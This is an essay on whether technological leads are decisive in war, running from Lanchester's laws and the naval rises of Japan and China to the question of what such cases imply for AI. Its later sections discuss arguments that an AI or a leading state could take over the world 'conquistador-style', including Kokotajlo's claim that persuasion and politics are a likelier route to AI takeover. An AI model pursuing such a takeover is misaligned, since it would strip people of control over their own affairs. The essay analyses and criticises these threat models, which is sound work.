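The square law fits other battles less well. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that it did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Stymfal's review of earlier work describes one researcher who thought the linear law best fitted the fighting in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and another who thought neither law fitted well. Studies of the battle of Kursk in 1943 disagree in much the same way. Johnson (1989) tested the square law on mock battles at a US Army training centre and suggested a different law.

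*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) found that the square law did not hold in the air. Lanchester had expected it to, because many aircraft can attack one from every side. In the campaigns studied, attackers and defenders did not benefit equally from numbers, and an outnumbered defender often did better by spreading its fighters out.

The assumptions fit naval battles best. Lanchester pointed out that a fleet cannot dig in and that gunners aim every shot at a particular ship. In his day, ships could also fire from four or five miles away, so many could concentrate their fire on one. Hughes agrees, and adds that gunfire on land often works by making the enemy take cover, which the equations do not count. He describes a thesis by T. R. Beall that reproduced past naval battles with simple equations, but only after Beall had put in the actual hit rates,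 targets and times of firing. Without those, no model could have predicted the results, however detailed.

The laws are therefore more useful for estimating how large a lead must be than for forecasting who will win. They give good reason to doubt that twice the performance is enough to beat twice the numbers when both sides can concentrate their fire. At Jutland, Germany was outnumbered 37 to 21 and would have needed ships about three times as effective as Britain's to compensate, but its ships were not close to that.

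### Does a lead become decisive past a certain point?

Tollast and Watling argue that the benefits of a technological lead are non-linear. A small lead may bring almost no advantage, a larger one brings an advantage that good training and tactics can offset, and a still larger one brings overmatch.

Tollast and Watling's example of a large lead that still fell short is Khe Sanh, an American base in Vietnam that North Vietnamese troops besieged for 77 days in 1968. American aircraft dropped 98,721 tons of bombs, and American guns fired over 158,000 rounds, against perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 from the North Vietnamese. The Americans had aerial photographs and sensors that detected footsteps and voices, while the North Vietnamese had no aircraft there. But the besiegers hid, spread out and used bad weather, and the sensors did not make American fire much more accurate. The base held, the besiegers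 suffered far heavier losses, and the Americans later withdrew. They conclude that American reconnaissance was advanced but not good enough to make the extra firepower decisive.

They also argue that soldiers' beliefs about a gap can matter as much as its actual size. Some Allied units in Normandy in 1944 moved sluggishly because they thought German equipment was better, although on the whole it was not.

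Under the square law, a steady improvement in weapons already produces a sharp change in results, as the example of the 10 new ships shows. Overmatch goes further, because the weaker side cannot make up the difference by fighting better. In the equations, overmatch occurs when *b* falls to nearly zero because the weaker side cannot reach, pierce or find the other. A lead in range, armour or concealment is therefore more likely to produce overmatch than a lead in rate of fire, which raises *a* but leaves the enemy able to shoot back.

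The political scientist Stephen Biddle puts much more weight on how armies fight. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that armies can survive it only by using what he calls the modern system. Troops take cover, spread out, move in small independent groups and suppress the enemy with supporting fire. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. New weapons do limited damage to an army that does all this well, but increasing damage to one that does not. On this view, the value of a technological lead depends on how exposed the enemy is.

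One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood, a British-led attack in Normandy in July 1944. Tollast and Watling recount that the Allies had far more artillery, tanks and aircraft, and that their aircraft dropped the equivalent of 8 kilotons of explosive on the German positions. The attack still failed to achieve its aims. Biddle found no overall German technical edge that could explain this. He argues that the attack failed because the Germans defended in depth while British tanks advanced in masses without enough infantry. He similarly attributes the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War to Iraqi mistakes that left troops exposed to advanced weapons.

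Biddle's theory is about twentieth-century land warfare, but it also fits some earlier cases. The Māori at Gate Pā had cover from Cameron's guns, while the Khalifa's men had little on the plain at Omdurman. But cover did not always save the weaker side, since Kitchener took the fortified camp on the Atbara.

Ships also have little cover at sea. The German cruisers that British battlecruisers sank off the Falklands had nothing to hide behind. Biddle's argument is therefore strongest for armies on broken ground, and overmatch is more realistic for ships and aircraft in the open.

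## What decides how quickly rivals catch up?

A technological lead at sea lasts only until the weaker navy gets similar ships, and before 1914 a government with good credit could order them from abroad. A British yard could deliver a first-class battleship in about three years. Training officers and crews to fight in it took ten years or more, and developing an industry to build such ships took even longer. China and Japan both bought modern warships from Europe in the 1880s, yet when their fleets fought in 1894, China lost five ships and Japan lost none.

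### Buying warships abroad

Naval technology spread fastest through private shipbuilders. Armstrong, a British firm with a shipyard and gun works on the Tyne, sold warships to Chile, Argentina, Brazil, China, Japan and several European states. The British government rarely objected, since foreign orders gave work to the yards and skilled workers that the Royal Navy would need in a war.

Brazil could not build dreadnoughts itself, but it could afford to buy them. In 1906 it ordered three ordinary battleships in Britain, then switched to dreadnoughts once the new type appeared. The British firm Armstrong began *Minas Geraes* in April 1907 and delivered it in January 1910, three months after Germany's first dreadnought entered service. It had twelve 12-inch guns, two more than *Dreadnought*. Vickers, another British firm, delivered *São Paulo* later that year. Brazil then owned two dreadnoughts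 before France, Russia, Italy or Japan had finished one.

The navy that received them had changed much less. In November 1910 the crews of both ships mutinied against flogging and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro, and the government gave way. In 1917 Brazil offered the ships to the British fleet, which declined them because of their poor condition. The next year fourteen of *São Paulo*'s eighteen boilers failed on the way to a refit in New York. Brazil's lead over its neighbours lasted until 1914, when Argentina received the first of two dreadnoughts it had ordered from American yards.

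Buyers also depended on the seller's goodwill. In August 1914 Britain seized two dreadnoughts that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Brazil had originally ordered one of them as its third dreadnought.

Some navies hired foreigners to teach skills that did not come with a ship. Commander Archibald Douglas took a British mission of 34 men to Tokyo in 1873 to train Japanese naval officers, and China later employed the British officer William Lang in its northern fleet. News of a weapon's success also led other countries to adopt it, as happened with the breech-loading rifle after Prussia's victories. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) calls this kind of influence "demonstration effects".

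Spies helped only if their own side acted on what they found. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), German naval yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept developing older designs until late 1905, while the navy ignored reports about *Dreadnought*. Captured equipment could be useful for years, though capturing a ship did not give a country the ability to build another. Japan took the battleship *Zhenyuan* from China in 1895 and still had it in the fleet at Tsushima ten years later.

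### Cost and organisation

In his adoption-capacity theory, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organizational change it requires. The expense depends on the price of each weapon and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organizational change is especially great if the innovation alters what an armed force regards as its main task or threatens the standing of its senior officers.

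The two obstacles favour different states. Air University Press' *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book of the same name, gives nuclear weapons as his example of an innovation that was expensive but required little reorganisation. These weapons widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else.

Disruptive innovations can hurt the leading power instead. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that it at first wanted carriers mainly to spot where battleships' shells fell. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could attack on their own. Carrier warfare is expensive and hard to organise, so most navies have preferred to counter it with submarines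 and missiles.

Like Fisher's critics, Horowitz thinks dreadnoughts helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain, because these countries had no large, outdated fleet to remake or abandon. But a dreadnought did the same job as the ships it replaced, under the same admirals, so the main obstacle was money, which Britain had more of.

The main objection to Horowitz's theory is that it is hard to tell a state that could not adopt a weapon from one that did not want to. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, make this point about his statistical study of 233 terrorist groups, in which he found that older groups were less likely to take up suicide bombing. They argue that he treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to. When they added a measure of how much each group stood to gain, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant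 in seven of nine versions of the test.

Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if it had disappeared by then, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. They accept that organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general. Navies, too, can be slow to adopt an innovation they are able to use. Germany was slow to design an all-big-gun ship partly because Tirpitz feared that costlier battleships would lose him political support.

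### Why copying became harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that imitation used to be quick because a country could copy a weapon with factories and skills it already had, and because the knowledge it needed was simple enough to write down or to see in the finished product. In 1900, for example, the same machine tools could make sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Carmakers began making aircraft during the First World War.

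Both conditions have weakened as weapons have become more complex. By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with many others, so designers rely on experience they cannot fully put into words. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

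Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22, the American stealth fighter. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had halted research on turbines and long-range guns. Yet they judge that it matched *Dreadnought* within three to five years. A British company set up a turbine plant in Germany, and by 1910–11 German firms without foreign partners were also making good turbines. Tests in about 1907 found a new German rangefinder about as good as the best British one. Hit rates at Jutland were similar, at 2.45 per cent of heavy shells for the British and 2.3 per cent for the Germans. China had spent about twenty years on stealth aircraft by 2018 and still had an inferior fighter, despite extensive spying and far more access to foreign technology than Germany had.

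Their account makes Germany's success look a little too easy. *Nassau*, its first dreadnought, still had piston engines, and the first German battleships with turbines did not join the fleet until 1912. The evidence on China is also out of date. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and outside analysts think China has since built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. How well the J-20 performs relative to the F-22 is harder for them to judge.

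Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, doubts that *Dreadnought* and stealth aircraft are comparable. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he argues that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more easily. Gilli and Gilli reply, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that turbines and long-range fire control were still very new in 1906, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier stealth aircraft. Their point about *Dreadnought* is fair, but one ship and one aircraft cannot show whether copying became harder over time or whether stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships.

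Farley also objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade or about legal barriers such as export controls. One of their own examples supports him. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union tools that were accurate enough. The propellers were too complex to copy from stolen plans alone, but a willing supplier could still provide much of what the Soviets lacked.

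### Electricity and the industrial base

Some technologies spread through an armed force in hundreds of uses rather than as a single weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies electricity as the main example of a general-purpose technology, defined as one that keeps improving, has many different uses and makes other technologies more valuable. Ding and Dafoe argue that its military effects are broad and slow, and come partly through higher output in civilian factories.

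Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but it took until 1914 for about half the British battle fleet to have director firing, in which one officer used electricity to aim and fire a ship's guns together. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Horowitz describes this kind of organisational obstacle.

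Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour states with a strong civilian industry in that technology, because most of the engineers, companies and new ideas are outside the armed forces. Horowitz expects commercial technologies to spread faster, which makes a first mover's advantage harder to keep. His example is the railway, which countries built mainly to carry goods. But rivals could get a technology quickly and still be slow to learn to use it well. Horowitz notes that by the middle of the nineteenth century all of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, and Prussia was the first to combine them effectively in war.

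To test their idea, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and depended on foreign parts. When Germany destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders sent by radio and captured some 100,000 soldiers. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which have few civilian uses. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that general backwardness does not explain Russia's trouble with electricity.

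The comparison supports Ding and Dafoe's argument less clearly than they need it to. Submarines ran on electric motors under water, and Russia relied on Germany for their diesel engines, so its submarine force also suffered from industrial weakness. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg had other causes too, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalising from one technology.

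*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's later book about economic power, raises two further objections that also apply here. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think the theory focuses too much on domestic institutions and neglects reliance on foreign suppliers. That reliance was central to the naval rise of Japan, which had bought nearly all its best ships abroad.

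### From Kagoshima to the Yalu

In 1862 samurai from Satsuma, a powerful domain in southern Japan, killed a British merchant who had got in the way of their lord's procession. Satsuma refused to pay compensation, so a British squadron under Vice-Admiral Augustus Kuper went to its capital, Kagoshima, in August 1863. When Kuper seized three Satsuma steamers, the shore batteries opened fire.

British shells and rockets burned part of the city, but Satsuma's batteries killed the captain of Kuper's flagship. The squadron's new Armstrong breech-loading guns malfunctioned 28 times in 365 shots. Kuper left without landing troops. Satsuma paid £25,000 and then turned to Britain for ships and training. Two years later it secretly sent students there.

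Satsuma helped overthrow Japan's military government in 1868, and its men later dominated the new national navy. One of them was Tōgō Heihachirō, who had helped defend Kagoshima at fifteen. He trained in Britain for most of the 1870s. The navy also hired the French designer Louis-Émile Bertin, who worked in Japan from 1886 to 1890.

China had started just as early. It opened a modern shipyard at Fuzhou in the late 1860s with French engineers, but a French squadron destroyed the local fleet in 1884 and shelled the yard. The next year China's northern fleet received *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan* from a German shipbuilder. Each had four 12-inch guns and armour up to 14 inches thick, and Japan had no comparable ships. Bertin responded with three cruisers that each carried a single 12.6-inch gun.

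China had the stronger ships for nine years but bought almost no large warships after 1888. Lang, its British adviser, resigned in 1890 after Chinese officers refused to recognise his authority. Japan kept buying faster cruisers and quick-firing guns, whose improved breeches and recoil mechanisms let them fire several times as fast as older guns of the same size.

The Chinese and Japanese fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894. Admiral Ding Ruchang, a former cavalry officer, formed the Chinese ships roughly side by side. Vice-Admiral Itō Sukeyuki brought the Japanese ships across their front in single file, and his four fastest cruisers attacked the weak ships at the end of the Chinese line.

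Quick-firing guns wrecked the smaller Chinese ships and swept the decks of the larger ones. Bertin's big guns fired only about a dozen shells between them and contributed little. *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan* took hundreds of hits that did not pierce their main armour. One 12-inch Chinese shell killed or wounded about a hundred men on the Japanese flagship, but the Chinese gunners had few explosive shells for their heavy guns. The surviving ships retreated to Weihaiwei, where Ding killed himself and Japan captured or destroyed the ships in February 1895.

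| Battle | Fleets | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kagoshima, August 1863 | 7 British warships; Satsuma's shore batteries | More than 10 British dead; about 5 Satsuma dead, 3 steamers |
| Yalu, September 1894 | Japan: 10 main warships and 2 lesser ones; China: 10 warships, joined later by 2 more | China: 5 ships, about 850 dead; Japan: no ships, 90 to 180 dead |
| Yellow Sea, August 1904 | Japan: 4 battleships and 2 armoured cruisers in the main line; Russia: 6 battleships | No ship sunk in the battle |
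| Tsushima, May 1905 | Japan: 4 battleships and 8 armoured cruisers; Russia: 8 battleships, 3 coastal battleships and 1 armoured cruiser in the main line | Russia: all 8 battleships, 4,400 to 5,000 dead; Japan: 3 torpedo boats, 117 dead |

### Why China lost

The best-known explanation is corruption. The court spent naval funds on rebuilding the Summer Palace for the Empress Dowager Cixi, though historians disagree about how much. The missing money helps explain why the fleet had so few quick-firing guns, but not its poor formation or lack of good ammunition.

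The historian John Rawlinson put more weight on China's lack of a single navy. China had four regional fleets under different officials, and most of the southern ships stayed out of the war. After the surrender at Weihaiwei, a Chinese officer asked the Japanese to return one ship because it belonged to the Guangdong fleet, which he said had taken no part in the fighting.

Benjamin Elman, a historian of Chinese science, objects to treating the defeat as proof that China's whole attempt to modernise had failed. Before the war, many observers thought China's fleet was equal or superior to Japan's, and its arsenals also compared well. In his view, people reinterpreted thirty years of reform because of one lost war.

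Rawlinson and Elman can both be right. Horowitz's emphasis on organisation fits the comparison well, because China and Japan could both afford European ships but only Japan created a unified navy to use them. Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on industry explains less, because in 1894 neither country could build a first-class battleship and China was not clearly behind Japan in heavy industry.

### Tsushima

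Victory over China made it much easier for Japan to buy more ships. China had to pay an indemnity of about £38 million, and Japan spent a large part of it on its armed forces. By 1902 Japan had six modern battleships, all built in British yards, and six armoured cruisers, four of them British-built. Two more cruisers came from Italy in 1904, just as war with Russia began. Mines sank two of the battleships on one day in May that year.

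Russia sent most of its Baltic fleet on a voyage of some 18,000 miles to replace its losses in the Pacific. Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky reached the strait of Tsushima, between Korea and Japan, on 27 May 1905. His eight battleships carried 26 twelve-inch guns. Tōgō, who now commanded the Japanese fleet, had four battleships with 16. All twelve battleships were pre-dreadnoughts, and Russia's four newest were more recent than any of Tōgō's. Japan's armoured cruisers gave it more medium guns.

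Tōgō's ships were making about 15 knots, several knots faster than the Russians, and he used this speed to cut across the head of their line. The battleship *Oslyabya* sank about an hour after the firing started, and three more battleships had sunk by nightfall. Torpedo boats attacked through the night, and most of the remaining heavy ships surrendered the next morning. Only a cruiser and two destroyers reached Vladivostok. The Russians lost about forty men for every man the Japanese lost, although the two fleets had ships of the same generation.

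Some of the Russian battleships were old and slow, but age does not explain the result, since three of the four newest sank and the fourth surrendered. The long voyage had fouled the Russians' hulls, the ships were overloaded with coal, and crews full of new recruits had little ammunition for practice. Tōgō's men had been at war for over a year and had just spent months on gunnery training. Japanese shells also had a more powerful explosive and a sensitive fuse, while many Russian shells failed to go off.

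An earlier battle helps to separate the effect of the crews from that of the ships. In the Yellow Sea in August 1904, much the same Japanese fleet fought Russia's Pacific squadron for hours without sinking a ship. The Russians fought on roughly even terms until a shell killed their admiral and threw their line into confusion. Their battleships were no better on the whole than the ones at Tsushima, but they had not just sailed halfway round the world. Japanese gunnery also improved between the two battles.

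Radio helped Tōgō find the Russians. A Japanese scout sighted them before dawn and reported by wireless. Rozhestvensky, whose navy had pioneered jamming the year before, refused to let one of his ships jam the signals. Japan's electrical industry was still small, so this success poses a problem for Ding and Dafoe's argument. They could reply that radio scouting was only one use of electricity, and that a country can master one use without a broad industry.

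Japan's shipbuilders took longer to catch up than its sailors. In May 1905 a Japanese yard began *Satsuma*, a battleship designed for twelve 12-inch guns, five months before work started on *Dreadnought*. Japan could not get enough of the guns, so the ship had only four, plus twelve 10-inch guns, and took until 1910 to finish. Gilli and Gilli write that by 1912–13 Japan had large warships that were bigger and faster than Britain's. But Vickers built the best of them, the battlecruiser *Kongō*, in England. Japanese yards then built three sister ships and completed the last in 1915.

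## What do writers on AI infer from these cases?

Some writers on AI think a lead of a few years, or even months, could soon decide who controls the world, and they cite Cortés, Albuquerque and the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence. By comparison, Japan took about fifty years after the shelling of Kagoshima to build its own battlecruisers. The conquests by Cortés and Albuquerque show that a small group can seize power without being stronger than everyone else combined. But they are weak evidence that a small technological lead is enough, because Spain's lead in weapons was large and local allies supplied most of the soldiers.

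### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. A state with this advantage could keep control of every rival at once, which Britain could not do even when it had by far the largest navy.

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months would have no rival at a similar stage. If it took decades, others would have time to catch up.

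Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. In his summary, they held that an entity could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. It would have to start out as strong as China or the United States, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. He later called this the "China argument": China is far more capable than any one person but cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be more capable than China.

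### Three conquests as precedents

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, put forward the conquests as counterexamples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each defeated much richer and more populous states with around a thousand men or fewer, and with little help from home.
2. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. They also knew little about the places they attacked and fought among themselves.
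3. Three such successes from one corner of Europe within a few decades are too many to put down to luck or individual genius.
4. The likeliest explanation is a moderate lead in technology combined with greater diplomatic and strategic cunning, which came from experience.
5. An AI could have a similar edge over people, or over other AIs.

He concluded that a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think. He also warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI.

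Kokotajlo argued that equipment was not enough. He imagined Cortés training 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then leaving, and doubted that the warriors would have conquered Mexico.

The third premise is the weakest. Kokotajlo denied choosing only successes and wrote that the conquistadors had not had many failed attempts. But by Restall's count they failed more often than they succeeded, and Albuquerque himself failed at Calicut and Aden.

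The first premise is true only of the Europeans. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so his coalition may have been as large as the enemy's force. The conquest therefore shows that a conqueror need not start with more power than its opponents, but it doesn't show that a conqueror can win without gathering comparable power along the way.

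### The argument about disease

Matthew Barnett replied that disease had destroyed American societies and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Africans had more immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

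Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He argued that even if disease had killed 90 per cent of a region's people, the conclusion would only change from a small force beating a region 10,000 times its size to beating one 1,000 times its size. He added that if disease had kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there was little evidence against the power of their weapons or cunning.

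Barnett objected that a state that loses nine-tenths of its population may keep less than a tenth of its power, because the survivors may be sick or hungry and the chain of command may have collapsed. He also thought Albuquerque's capture of trading ports was too different from the overthrow of an empire to be much use as evidence about AI.

In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew it after reading "three giant history books". One was almost certainly William Prescott's 1840s account, which relies heavily on Spanish sources.

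The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, since smallpox arrived only after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan. But he should have kept the caveat, because both conquerors benefited from existing local wars. Such chaos is common, as Kokotajlo says, but not every target is divided in this way.

Barnett suggested a different lesson, that AI safety researchers should worry about AI systems creating pandemics. That danger is serious regardless of whether smallpox or steel did more to defeat the Aztecs in 1521.

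### How small was the Spanish lead?

Another reader challenged the second premise by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies in military technology. Devereaux argues that a Roman or Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages as the Spanish. If he is right, the conquests are evidence about the effects of a very large lead.

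Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but doubted that equipment alone would have been enough. The two positions are compatible, since the Spaniards could have had a very large lead in weapons and still needed allies.

One reader argued that Portugal's ships were exactly suited to its aims because, unlike other Indian Ocean shipping, they did not have to follow the monsoon winds. Kokotajlo said this argument made him more confident that technology had been necessary. The argument also suggests that the kind of lead mattered more than its overall size.

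Kokotajlo offered Japan as a test of his idea about experience. In 1853 an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government beforehand, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence despite inferior weapons. Kokotajlo did not think the warning and the ruler's distance were the main reason, and the United States was not trying to conquer Japan.

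### A 20-year lead in weapons

Later in 2020 Kokotajlo described the weapons that an advanced military might have by 2040, including rifles that aim themselves and swarms of cheap drones. He thought better intelligence and command systems would matter more than everything else on his list. He argued that AI might develop all of this much sooner, and that a side 20 years ahead might be able to take over the world "conquistador-style". He considered persuasion and politics a much more likely route to an AI takeover than war.

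A reader objected that the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had both failed despite technological leads of probably more than 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that rival superpowers had armed the insurgents, who had up-to-date versions of some of the weapons that mattered most. He added that both sides were competing for the population's support rather than trying to destroy an army. He also thought a 20-year lead means more now than it did in 1500 because technology changes faster.

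John Wentworth, an AI researcher, explains those defeats better. A victor can destroy the enemy's ability to fight, make a deal with leaders who can enforce it, or build a new government. He thinks Western powers have mostly needed to build a new government in recent wars, and that better weapons help little with that. Cortés had an easier task because he could take over a working tribute system.

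Kokotajlo's forecast about drones was good. By early 2025, drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties in the war between Ukraine and Russia, according to a senior Ukrainian politician. But both sides had them in huge numbers, so the technology transformed the war without letting either side dominate.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to states instead of rogue AIs. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI able to do AI research would lead in about a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence to give a decisive strategic advantage by speeding up every field of science and technology. If a century of military progress took only a few years, a lead of a year or two, or perhaps even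 of months, could decide a war.

He used the Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with six weeks of air attacks and a 100-hour ground war. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 240 in combat | Usually estimated at 20,000 to 50,000 |
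| Tanks lost | About 30 | More than 3,000 |

The usual estimates imply roughly 80 to 200 Iraqi deaths for each coalition soldier killed in combat, though some estimates of Iraqi deaths are far lower. The top of that range is about the loss ratio at Omdurman. But the coalition had about 795,000 troops, so this was not a small force beating a large one.

Biddle studied the war and found that technology alone could not explain the low losses. American marines also had low losses, even though their older tanks lacked many of the army's advantages. Iraqi troops had often piled sand in front of their vehicles instead of digging them in. The sand did not stop modern shells and made the vehicles easier to find.

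Biddle also used a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a battle between American cavalry and Iraq's Republican Guard. American losses rose when he removed American technology, and also when he corrected the Iraqi mistakes, so the same technological lead would probably have achieved less against a more skilful army.

The coalition also had a limited aim, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. A Hoover Institution essay credits the success of 1991 to clear and achievable political goals and contrasts it with Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad within weeks but then spent years fighting insurgents.

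### Diffusion, sabotage and nuclear weapons

Some recent work suggests that a lead in AI could be decisive. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, without attacking anyone, if AI let its growth keep accelerating. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that democracies must win the race to general AI, but warns that the winner would still face existential risks from superintelligence.

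Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They also think the knowledge needed to build powerful models spreads too widely for governments to contain. If both claims are right, rivals may obtain a technology before the leader has learned to use it well, as happened with railways in the nineteenth century.

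In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a project that seemed close to giving one state dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. This threat can work only if rivals can tell how far ahead the leader is and can reach its computers. Developers keep some of their strongest models secret, so a rival might act too late or attack for no good reason.

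Nuclear weapons are a greater obstacle, because several states today could destroy an attacker's cities, whereas the Aztecs could not strike Spain. According to *AGI as National Security*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence might neutralise these weapons with advanced sensors and swarms of drones. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied to such arguments in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They accept that AI could make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, but expect deterrence to survive because an attacker would need near-perfect success and defenders could adapt.

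Arithmetic supports them. If a state has 300 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent, 15 remain. The leading state would have to be confident of stopping those as well, using defences it had never tested in a real nuclear war.

### Turning months into progress

A lead in months means more when technology changes faster. If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader after a fixed delay, the size of the lead is the delay multiplied by the speed of progress:

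*lead in years of normal progress* = *calendar lead* × *speed relative to normal*

| Calendar lead | At normal speed | At twice normal speed | At ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Progress would have to run at about 34 times the normal speed for a seven-month lead to match 20 years, the low estimate of the Gulf War lead.

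The best evidence on the current speed comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

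The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

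In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, notes that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra therefore thinks the result implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves.

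Better methods also require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the improvement in methods rises with the square root of the work. Tripling the improvement would take nine times as much work. She rounds this up to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up.

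Cotra warns that the acceleration in AI progress could compound and, on a naive extrapolation, lead to superintelligence within a year. But when researchers work ten times as fast, AI progress currently only about doubles in speed, so a seven-month lead would equal about fourteen months of progress at the earlier pace. Military progress may not speed up as much, because a state also has to design, build and learn to use new weapons, and faster engineering may not make factories any faster.

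A short burst of progress can also be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, suggests that the model's jump in ability may have come partly from an unusually large training run. If so, progress could slow again as computing power returns to its trend.

### How large are the leads now?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A later issue reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

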